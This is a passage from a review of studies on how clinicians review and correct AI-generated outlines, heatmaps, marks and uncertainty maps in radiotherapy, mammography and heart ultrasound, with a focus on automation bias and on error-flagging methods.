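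Arjmandi and colleagues offer two explanations. The oncologists might have trusted the AI too readily (automation bias), or they might have seen the remaining faults and decided that the outline was good enough. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Reviewers who overlook faults need help seeing them, while reviewers who see faults and leave them need to know how large a fault the measurement can tolerate.

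The study included only two oncologists and one AI product, but its findings match those of Maret and colleagues' heart ultrasound study, in which a shared starting outline also improved agreement far more than accuracy.

### Do experts know which changes matter?

To judge whether an outline is good enough, a clinician needs some idea of how its errors will affect the result. *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations* (Willmann, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The researchers made 54 altered versions of the target outlines from 14 patients. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists predicted whether each alteration would make the dose to nearby healthy organs better, worse or no different. The researchers compared these predictions with the doses in standardised treatment plans.

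The experts labelled 46% of the harmless alterations "worse". Four alterations improved the dose to healthy organs, and the experts identified none of them. The experts also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 to 0.74 between pairs of experts.

Most of these mistakes were overcautious. A reviewer who calls too many changes harmful wastes time on corrections that make no difference, but she may still catch the dangerous ones. The results are better evidence that experts cannot rank outline changes by importance than that they miss harmful ones. Poor ranking is still a problem, because a reviewer with ten minutes may spend them on the wrong part of the outline.

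Software did better at the same kind of task. In *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor*, Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict the radiation dose from the outlines, without calculating a full treatment plan. On 54 altered outlines, it judged the effect on dose more accurately and faster than three oncologists. In *Clinician-AI Performance Comparison on Contour Corrections*, Kamath reports that a related tool, which ranks outlines by their predicted effect on dose, outperformed three of four experts.

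The equivalent for LVEF is much simpler if the software calculates the number from the outline. A cardiologist can drag the border and see at once whether a doubtful stretch of wall changes the result by one point or by eight, but she still has to decide where the border belongs.

### When the AI outline is the better starting point

The strongest evidence in favour of AI outlines comes from ELAISA, a randomized trial of 97 radiation oncologists from 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries (Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues, 2024, *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*). The trial randomized whole institutions so that colleagues worked under the same conditions. One group outlined eight organs in the head and neck by hand, and the other edited AI outlines. Three experts who had not seen the AI's work supplied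 the reference outlines.

In the first round, the AI group had higher Dice coefficients for five of the eight organs. The median gain was 0.10 for the oral cavity, 0.07 for the parotid (a salivary gland), 0.05 for the optic nerve, 0.04 for the spinal cord and 0.02 for the jawbone. The AI also saved time on five organs, including more than six minutes on the jawbone. A teaching session on the outlining guidelines clearly improved the outlines of only two organs.

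The AI also prevented many of the worst mistakes. In the trial, 2.5% of the manual outlines had a Dice coefficient below 0.4, against 0.2% of the AI-assisted ones. In five of the manual outlines, the oncologist marked entirely the wrong place. Rasmussen and colleagues calculate that this amounts to one missed organ for every 18 patients. A fair assessment of the risk from AI outlines has to compare it with the manual error rate, because tired people also make gross errors when they start from a blank image.

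Oncologists accepted 24% of the AI outlines without edits, and about two-thirds of the participants did so at least once. Only 30% of these untouched outlines were better than the average in their group for the same patient. Since an untouched outline is the AI's original output, the colleagues who edited it must usually have improved it.

The results of ELAISA and the prostate study are consistent if reviewers' final outlines tend to fall somewhere between the AI's outline and the one they would have drawn themselves. The AI's outline then helps when it is better than the reviewer's own and can do harm when it is worse. In ELAISA, the AI agreed closely with the experts, and many participants did not specialise in head and neck cancer. In the prostate study, two very experienced oncologists started from target outlines that were clearly worse than their own.

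The Essen figures give a rough idea of how accurate an AI outline must be to improve on outlining by hand. Suppose an oncologist who works by hand is typically 3 mm off, and that she corrects 30% of the error in any AI outline. She does better with the AI if its outline is less than about 4.3 mm off, because the 70% of the error she leaves is then less than 3 mm. If the AI is 8 mm off, she finishes 5.6 mm off and would have done better by hand. Real reviewers probably correct a larger share of large errors, so this calculation overstates the error that remains after they review a very inaccurate outline.

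ELAISA cannot show how clinicians respond to a bad AI outline. Rasmussen and colleagues say it is unknown how wrong an outline would have to be before clinicians noticed and went back to manual work. The outlines were never used for treatment, and most participants completed the cases alongside their ordinary duties, so they may have been less careful than with a real patient.

### What happens when serious errors are rare

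In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) measured how often outlining software fails badly. They ran a commercial product on the scans of 500 head and neck patients and compared its outlines of four organs with clinicians' outlines. They used carefully outlined scans from 50 patients to establish the normal range of Dice coefficients for each organ, and counted any outline whose coefficient was more than three standard deviations below the average as a possible gross failure.

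This rule flagged 44 of the 2,000 outlines. The clinician's outline was wrong in 20 of them, and the software failed in the other 24, or 1.2% of the 2,000. The failure rate ranged from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the jawbone. Fifteen failures involved unusual anatomy, such as a surgical metal plate that the software included in the jawbone. Dental metal had disturbed the image in four, the patient was lying in an unusual position in three, and two had no obvious cause.

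If a hospital group produces 10,000 outlines a year and 1% are seriously wrong, it has 100 bad outlines. Reviewers who catch 75% of them, about the rate in the OSAIRIS test, would miss 25. The table shows how the number missed changes with better software or less effective review.

| Share of outlines seriously wrong | Bad outlines in 10,000 | Pass if reviewers catch 75% | Pass if reviewers catch 50% |
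|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 or 3 | 5 |

Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and Temple and Rowbottom warn that people may miss errors they seldom encounter. Someone who checks 20 outlines a day would see a serious error about once a week if 1% of outlines had one, but only once every ten working weeks if 0.1% did. If the catch rate does fall, a test with many planted errors would overestimate how well the same reviewers do in routine work.

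Better software can be safer overall even if reviewers become much less watchful. In the table, a tenfold drop in failures reduces the number that get past reviewers from 25 to 5. However, each remaining error is more likely to be missed, and a hospital that has seen no problems for months has little evidence that its reviewers would notice one.

If a second reviewer also caught 75% of bad outlines, independently of the first, the number that pass would fall from 25 to about 6 out of 100. The Essen consensus suggests the real benefit could be smaller, because two people who start from the same faulty outline tend to leave the same error uncorrected.

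Reviewers can also report errors that don't exist. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* tested whether reviewers of automated radiotherapy plans noticed safety margins that differed from their clinic's usual practice. Putting the margin in the structure's name did not help them, and they often flagged cases that contained no error. If reviewers alter 2% of the 9,900 good outlines in the example, they make 198 unnecessary changes, well over twice the number of serious errors they catch.

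Temple and Rowbottom conclude that departments should eventually stop having people inspect every outline and instead choose cases for closer review. Their data partly support this, since most of the failures had a recognisable cause, such as earlier surgery or dental metal. But they studied only gross failures. Such a rule would have missed most of the moderate errors in Essen, which the patient's history would not necessarily have revealed.

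Checking also depends on who does it. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), a collection of conference abstracts from Europe's main radiotherapy society, compares five technologists who edited AI outlines. When colleagues judged the finished outlines blind, the technologist who had edited the left parotid gland least received the lowest ratings for it, with an average of 2.2 out of 3 outlines judged acceptable. Such differences are a reason for departments to audit edits over time, although a low editing rate can also mean that the AI's outlines were good.

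### What carries over to heart ultrasound

The tendency to stop too early probably carries over because the task is similar. A clinician sees a plausible line, compares it with a grey image and drags it. Cardiologists at Cedars-Sinai also reached values that depended on the outline they were given. But the figures of 72%, 81% and 30% should not carry over, because the conditions differ in several important ways.

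The most obvious difference between the studies is time. The implied editing time in the OSAIRIS evaluation was 10 to 15 minutes per patient, and the Essen physicians had up to ten minutes per case, while the cardiologists at Cedars-Sinai took a median of 54 seconds. The tasks explain part of this difference, since a radiotherapy case contains several organs that each extend through many CT slices, whereas an LVEF needs at most four outlines. A cardiologist can therefore examine each outline more closely in less time.

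Some errors are easier to find in a stack of slices. If an outline suddenly narrows on one slice, it will not match the outlines above and below, and a side view will show a notch. An ultrasound frame has no neighbouring slices, so a reviewer cannot use the rest of the organ to judge whether the outline is plausible. She can compare the two apical views, but they show different walls.

She has the video, which gives her an advantage over a reviewer of CT scans. She loses that advantage if the software shows the overlay only on two still frames, or if she doesn't play the video.

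How clearly the border shows may matter more than the type of scan. In the prostate study, editing worked well for the bladder and less well for the target and rectum. The ventricle may resemble the bladder in this respect on a good ultrasound image, but it is more like the prostate on a poor one where part of the wall is missing. Software that marks the missing parts with an uncertainty map might help.

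A cardiologist also sees a number beside the outline, whereas a radiotherapy reviewer usually edits the outlines before anyone has calculated the dose. The number could help the cardiologist, because an LVEF of 60% next to a ventricle that barely moves should make her suspicious of both the value and the outline. But it could also act as a second anchor, since the readers in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study moved towards an AI value even without an outline. If the number looks normal, she may see less reason to inspect the outline. None of the radiotherapy experiments tested an outline and a number together.

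Finally, radiotherapy planners expect outlines to be a few millimetres off and add a margin for it. LVEF has no such margin, so a treatment threshold of 35% applies to the reported number, including any error the reviewer left in it.

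## Do other visual explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong AI answers?

Reviewers often correct only part of an outline error, even when they can compare the outline with the scan. Researchers have also tested two other overlays on medical images, heatmaps and marks, with wrong AI answers. A heatmap colours the pixels that most influenced a model's answer. A mark is a box or shaded patch around a suspected finding, such as a possible tumour.

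### What can a clinician check?

All three displays can look like coloured shapes on a scan, but they mean different things.

| Display | What it indicates | What a clinician can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | The edge of the structure runs along this line | The visible edge |
| Mark | There may be a finding here, and probably none where there is no mark | The tissue under the mark, but the rest of the image only by searching it |
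| Heatmap | These pixels influenced the answer | Nothing, because the scan does not show what influenced the model |

A common type of heatmap shows how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each pixel. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that such a heatmap shows where the model focused but not what it focused on. Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the base of the right lung. The model may have responded to infected tissue, an old scar or a tube crossing that area. A clinician can see that this is a plausible place for pneumonia but still has to decide whether the patient has it.

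In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Mamun and colleagues (2026) examined heatmaps from two network designs at three sites. They concluded that overlap between a heatmap and the area marked as diseased should not count as evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

Clinicians may also reject a correct answer because its heatmap looks wrong. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that the AI correctly called malignant after eight readers had called it benign. Seven of the eight thought the AI had focused on the wrong region, and seven kept their original answer. The paper presents this case as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

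*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy. An outline does well by this standard if the software calculates the measurement from it. A mark, such as a box, meets the standard only partly. A radiologist can inspect the tissue inside the box, but to verify that the software has missed nothing, she has to search the whole image as she would without AI.

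### Heatmaps and deliberately wrong answers

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in *JAMA*, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

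The researchers deliberately trained some of the AI models to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians saw only the AI's answers, and the other half also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

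Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. An ordinary model raised it to 75.9%, or 77.4% with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with heatmaps. That last improvement was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost with the biased model.

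A 2026 mammography study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had a more encouraging result. They published the study in *European Radiology* as *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes its design. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with the AI's recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps. Each recommendation was a category on a scale of suspicion. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, an error small enough to be plausible.

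In some cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision. When the recommendation was wrong, heatmaps reduced the rate of automation bias from 36.1% to 17.8% overall and from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced readers. In other cases, the radiologists gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's. Heatmaps reduced the share of correct answers that they changed for the worse from 33.9% to 17.2%. Even with heatmaps, wrong recommendations led to a biased decision in nearly one case in five, and in about one in six among the most experienced readers.

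Each experience group had only two readers, so the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% is a drop from 25 biased decisions out of 60 to 12 out of 60. Pesapane and colleagues present the study as showing that the bias exists and can be reduced, not as estimating how common it is in screening.

### Why did heatmaps help in one study and not the other?

The most important difference may be how the errors arose. In the Michigan experiment, the heatmap came from the same biased model as the wrong answer. In Milan, the researchers changed the AI's recommendation afterward. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it still reflected the AI's original analysis and could contradict the new recommendation. A radiologist might see a low category beside a heatmap highlighting an irregular mass, and take a second look. When a model itself overlooks a mass, its heatmap probably won't highlight the mass either. The Milan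 result may therefore overstate how well heatmaps expose errors that a model makes on its own.

The readers also differed in expertise. Breast radiologists know what a cancer looks like, so a hint about where to look may be all they need. The Michigan participants were not imaging specialists. They had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that bone density was no reason to diagnose pneumonia, and then make the diagnosis without the AI's help. Two-thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Even participants who noticed that the AI had relied on bone density could not assume its answer was wrong, because an 80-year-old with fragile bones may well have pneumonia.

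The Milan radiologists always saw the heatmaps last. By then they had read every examination twice and spent a session with an AI that was often wrong, so they may have become more sceptical of it.

An earlier mammography experiment makes the error rate an unlikely explanation. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave 92 radiologists suggestions that were wrong 27% of the time, close to the rate in Milan. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong, and heatmaps made no significant difference.

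These heatmaps were imitations that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand. Readers had to click a button to see them, which they did in 83% of cases, but they kept them open for only 13% of the examination time. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they may have been less able than the Milan specialists to act on what a heatmap showed.

Larger studies give no consistent answer either. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments with at least 30 clinicians. Explanations of various kinds improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. An explanation that only makes an AI more convincing will help when the AI is right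 and do harm when it is wrong, so the average effect depends on how often the AI is right.

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it stops them from accepting wrong AI answers. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists said that explanations helped them confirm or challenge the AI's assessment of lung cancer. But in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false AI diagnoses they were given. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. A box with a written report did best overall, but 32% of the physicians' diagnoses with it were false and another 20% were partly false.

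### Marks, and places without marks

Missing marks can mislead readers, as wrong marks can. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten British breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

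The readers also looked less closely at the missed cancers, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47. The researchers, whose full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

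False marks did not have the same effect. In 14 cases that the software wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share they correctly judged cancer-free) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without AI. When they saw the software's three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%, only two readers raised a false alarm. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

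False marks were more harmful in a study of aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to read 20 brain scans with and without AI. Half the scans had at least one false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery. Without AI, the three inexperienced readers rated an aneurysm as "certainly absent" at 63.3% of these places. With the false marks, this fell to 23.3%, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced readers gave that rating at 63.3% of the places both with and without the false marks.

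The study's design encouraged readers to take the marks seriously. Kim and colleagues first showed them five correct examples to build trust, then told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The AI also clearly helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

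Experience may protect readers less than this study suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggested mammogram ratings. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were wrong, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to show where a suspected finding is, instead of only reporting that there is one. They used 90 chest X-rays and a fictional AI, which called four X-rays with lung cancer normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% when they saw only the AI's result, and 20.7% in a session where the AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas.

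The AI had called the X-rays with the missed cancers normal, so no box can have pointed to those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved readers effort and left them more attention for the rest. The evidence for this is weak, because the analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage comes from 20 readings, and the session with boxes always came last.

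A box can also speed up acceptance without improving judgement. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) compared explanations that pointed to part of a chest X-ray with explanations that showed typical examples of a disease. Physicians placed more "simple trust" in the first kind, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers measured simple trust by how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*.

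### Is an outline easier to check?

A cardiologist knows that the ventricle is there, so if the software leaves out part of it, she can see some of the cavity outside the line. When software misses a cancer on a mammogram, it leaves the image unmarked, just as it would a normal one. The large drop in sensitivity in the eye-tracking study therefore probably exaggerates the risk that clinicians will miss an obvious gap in an outline. It may be a better guide to subtle errors, where nothing on the screen looks unusual.

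Nicolson and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to check a measurement without an outline. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate. Adding heatmaps and similar images from the model's training data lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations. A clinician can't recalculate the age from a resemblance between two fetuses, but if the software calculates it from an ellipse around the skull, she can see whether the ellipse fits and correct it to get a new age.

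A viewer still has to know the anatomy to check an outline. The false marks in the aneurysm study were segmented regions that readers could compare with the vessels underneath. Experienced readers evidently recognised many of these marks as normal arteries, but beginners viewing the same images often could not. A clinician who rarely traces ventricles may similarly fail to notice when an outline follows the wrong edge.

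Outlines may also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of 12 breast radiologists, AI support improved accuracy. According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the radiologists spent longer looking at lesions but looked at less of the breast. This does more good than harm if the software has marked the right places. A cardiologist who spends her time following the coloured line on a heart ultrasound may not notice that the probe was at the wrong angle, that the valve is still open in the chosen frame, or that there is fluid around the heart.

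## Does marking where the outline may be wrong improve the check?

An ordinary overlay draws the same line everywhere, whether the edge underneath is sharp or invisible. An uncertainty map adds a coloured layer that shows where the segmentation is unstable, so a reviewer can concentrate there. Developers can also train a second network to predict errors in the outline, or have the software withhold a measurement that is likely to be wrong.

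### How ten models make a map

At Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues tested how such a map affects oncologists who correct AI outlines of the prostate and rectum (*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, 2025).

The researchers divided MRI scans from 434 patients into ten groups and trained ten models for each organ, leaving out a different group each time. On a new scan, each of the ten prostate models gives every voxel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means "certainly prostate". The average of the ten values determines the outline. Their standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary, determines the colour on a scale from blue to red.

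| Values from the ten models at one voxel | Average | Standard deviation | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | Inside the outline, low uncertainty |
| Five give 0.9 and five give 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | At the border, high uncertainty |
| All give 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | Outside the outline, low uncertainty |

The voxel in the bottom row might lie in the fat beside the prostate, or in a part of the prostate that all ten models missed. The map looks the same in both cases because it measures how much the models agree, and all ten can make the same mistake.

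### Four oncologists in Lund

Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of outlining experience corrected the AI's outlines for 35 patients in their usual planning software. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the map.

Three of them recorded their times. With the map, their median times per patient fell by 14%, 15% and 33%, or between 0.7 and 2 minutes. The fourth estimated seven minutes per patient for both sessions.

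Rogowski and colleagues also counted the voxels that the oncologists changed at each level of uncertainty. The map had its clearest effect on the areas that looked certain, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones. Where the standard deviation was below 0.1, the oncologists changed half as many prostate voxels as before. The researchers found no clear trend for the rectum.

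Leaving those areas alone is a benefit only if the outline there is correct, which the study did not test. It compared the edited outlines with the AI's originals, not with an independent reference, so the oncologists may have stopped making either pointless adjustments or corrections that the patient needed. In one case, an oncologist changed the prostate outline considerably without the map (a Dice coefficient of 0.91 against the original) and barely changed it with the map (0.98), but the study did not establish which version was better.

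One oncologist wrote that the map's colour sometimes revealed something to correct, and once prompted them to reconsider an edit that turned out to be wrong. But it also felt as if editing was "allowed" only within the colour, and the oncologist warned that inexperienced colleagues would rarely or never edit outside it. Another oncologist saw no benefit, because specialists already know that the uncertain areas are difficult. That oncologist still worked faster with the map, but reported less confidence in the final outlines.

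Some of the time saved may have come from practice, because the oncologists always had the map in the second session. Practice does not obviously explain why edits fell for the prostate but not for the rectum. But the researchers did not measure how much an oncologist's outlines vary from one attempt to the next, so they could not separate that variation from the effect of the map. The AI's outlines were also already very good, with median Dice coefficients of 0.97 to 0.99 against the versions edited without the map, so the study provides little evidence on whether a map helps oncologists find serious errors.

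### Why a missed region can look certain

Uncertainty is concentrated along the boundary because the models usually agree on where an organ is but place its edge a pixel or two apart. The experts who drew the training outlines disagreed there too. An uncertainty map therefore colours the edge of even a good outline. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, a 2026 paper, notes that the areas a map flags for review contain correct pixels as well as errors, and that checking the correct ones takes up the reviewer's time.

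An uncertainty map that colours the whole border has limited value for checking LVEF, because it doesn't show a cardiologist whether the outline is too large or too small, or whether the error is the same at end-diastole and end-systole.

The map can fail to mark a missed region because the models are similar. Any two of the ten Lund models shared eight-ninths of their training patients, and all ten were trained on outlines drawn under the same guidelines. If unusual anatomy is rare in the training scans, all the models may mishandle it in the same way. For example, if ten models trained on heart ultrasound all ended the ventricle short of the apex, the map would show a thin band of colour along the false end and nothing over the cavity beyond it.

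*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar problem in images of the retina, where a network sometimes labelled bright reflections as blood vessels. It gave these errors high confidence, and neither uncertainty method in the study reliably flagged them. In the examples in *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026), disagreement between separately trained models mostly highlighted boundaries and only weakly highlighted missed regions.

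Some uncertainty maps do flag regions the network missed. The radiotherapy paper got better results by adjusting the network's probabilities and also running it on altered copies of each scan. The resulting maps highlighted missed areas around the lymph nodes. In whole-body cancer scans, *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found raised uncertainty throughout missed tumours, although missed tumours were harder to pick out than false detections. A hospital would need to know how reliably a particular map highlights missed regions before letting staff skip the uncoloured areas.

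### Training a second network to find the errors

A more direct approach is to train a network on the mistakes themselves. In November 2026, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) published a method of this kind, RACE-Triage, in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*. It leaves the outline unchanged and marks the pixels most likely to be wrong:

1. *Collect realistic mistakes.* The researchers divide the training images into five groups. They train a segmentation network on four groups and run it on the fifth, then repeat this until every image has a mask from a network that never trained on it. Comparing these masks with the experts' masks shows which pixels are wrong.
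2. *Learn to predict them.* A second network receives the image, the mask, the segmentation network's probabilities and each pixel's distance from the outline. It learns to estimate the chance that each pixel is wrong.
3. *Divide the image.* The software separates a band of five pixels on either side of the outline from the rest of the image.
4. *Set two thresholds.* Using a separate set of images with expert masks, the software chooses one threshold for the band and another for the rest. Each is set so that, on average, no more than 20% of the errors in that area go unmarked.
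5. *Mark new images.* The software marks every pixel whose estimated chance of error reaches the threshold for its area.

A single threshold for the whole image can meet the 20% target while leaving the most important errors unmarked. Suppose a mask has 1,000 wrong pixels, of which 900 lie near the outline and 100 in a missed region farther away. If the software marks 850 of the nearby errors and none of the distant ones, only 15% of the errors are unmarked, but the reviewer gets no warning about the missed region.

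When the software uses separate thresholds for pixels near the outline and pixels elsewhere, the threshold elsewhere has to be lower. On the skin images, it marked pixels near the outline if their estimated chance of error was at least 26%, and other pixels if it was at least 12%.

The calculation also allows for the small number of calibration images. If Lᵢ is the share of errors left unmarked in calibration image i, and n images have errors in that area, the threshold must satisfy:

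(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The added 1 in the numerator represents an imaginary extra image in which the software leaves every error unmarked. The breast ultrasound set had only 49 calibration images with distant errors, so the average share of unmarked errors across them could not exceed 18.4%. If new images resemble the calibration images, this rule keeps the expected share at or below 20%.

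Paul and colleagues tested the method on 325 photographs of skin lesions and 98 breast ultrasound images.

| | Skin, one threshold | Skin, two thresholds | Breast ultrasound, one threshold | Breast ultrasound, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant errors left unmarked | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Errors near the outline left unmarked | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Average share of the image marked | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

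The two thresholds left fewer distant errors unmarked but gave the reviewer more to inspect. In the most heavily marked 5% of breast ultrasound images, the marks covered at least 38.5% of the picture. The segmentation was correct in nearly four-fifths of the marked area on both kinds of image. A reviewer who learns that most marks are false alarms may start to ignore them.

The method found more missed regions of a meaningful size, but the figures depend on how much of a region must be marked to count as found. On breast ultrasound, the software marked at least a tenth of the region in 76% of cases, compared with 61% with a single threshold. It marked at least half of the region in only 47%, compared with 32%. A mark over a small part of a missed lesion might prompt a radiologist to look again, but the study did not test this.

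Predicting errors worked better than measuring disagreement between models, the idea behind the Lund map. When each method marked 10% of a breast ultrasound image, disagreement between five models found 20% of the distant error pixels, and the second network, which predicts errors, found 43%. On skin images, the figures were 27% and 53%.

The software still missed some errors. In one image, the segmentation network missed a small lesion entirely and the second network assigned it only a slightly raised risk, so the software marked just part of it. Adjusting the threshold cannot solve this without marking much of the image, because the second network also failed to detect the error.

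The thresholds also failed on a different collection of skin images, where 26.2% of distant errors went unmarked, above the 20% limit. Recalibrating with 100 images from that collection lowered the average to 19.3% but increased the marked area from 13.9% to 16.2% of the image. When the researchers repeated this with 100 random divisions of the collection, the share of unmarked errors still exceeded 20% in 41 of them, because the limit applies to the long-run average and not to every group of patients. A hospital would therefore need its own expert outlines to set the thresholds, and to set them again after changing the segmentation software.

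No clinicians took part, so it is unknown whether the marks would lead to more corrections or faster reviews. The Lund study is a reason to also test whether reviewers notice errors outside the marks. If they treat unmarked areas as safe, they may stop noticing the fifth of distant errors that the method leaves unmarked.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole outline

Software can also judge an outline as a whole, an easier task to which uncertainty seems better suited. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) describes earlier work on brain tumours in which uncertainty did not reliably locate errors but, when combined across a whole scan, predicted which segmentations had failed. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) also found that uncertainty identified poor segmentations, whether "poor" meant a Dice coefficient of at most 0.60, 0.70 or 0.80.

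A check that relies on the segmentation network's own confidence can miss errors the network makes with high confidence. The radiotherapy paper *Automated confidence estimation in deep learning auto-segmentation for brain organs at risk* cites recommendations that quality checks be independent of the segmentation model, whose probabilities are typically poorly calibrated.

Yan, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a separate checking network for prostate radiotherapy, described in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation*. The network takes one MRI slice with one organ outlined and labels the outline "acceptable" or "revision required". The software runs the network 30 times with different connections switched off at random. If the results are too uncertain, it sends the slice to a clinician whatever the label.

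The network correctly labelled 93.9% of test slices and caught 96.9% of the faulty outlines. But half of the test outlines were faulty, which makes the results look better than they would in routine use. The published figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 9% of good outlines. If 1% of 10,000 outlines were faulty, it would catch about 97 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 900 false alarms.

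Yan and colleagues also used artificial faults, which they made by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening approved outlines by up to about two pixels, or 6 mm in each direction. Real AI errors may look different, and for LVEF a much smaller error can be serious. The researchers plan to have clinicians label real outlines for future training.

The choice of threshold depends on how much checking a department's clinicians can do. A threshold set to catch 98% of faulty prostate outlines flagged 3.2% of slices for a clinician to check. A stricter one caught every faulty prostate outline in the test but flagged 33.9% of slices.

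### Withholding the measurement

If the software is likely to be wrong, it can withhold its measurement and leave the clinician to make her own, so that she has no faulty number or outline to anchor her judgement. But it is hard to know when the software should withhold a measurement.

In an October 2026 study, Kabra and colleagues ran EchoNet and PanEcho on 4,010 four-chamber videos from 1,208 patients at a Boston hospital. Neither model calculates LVEF from an outline. The researchers compared the models' estimates with LVEF values that staff had measured from two views.

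EchoNet and PanEcho both tended to overestimate low LVEF values and underestimate high ones. The published trend for EchoNet implies that a typical patient with a measured LVEF of about 31.5% would get an estimate of about 38.5%, which crosses the 35% threshold for an implantable defibrillator. PanEcho's bias was slightly smaller.

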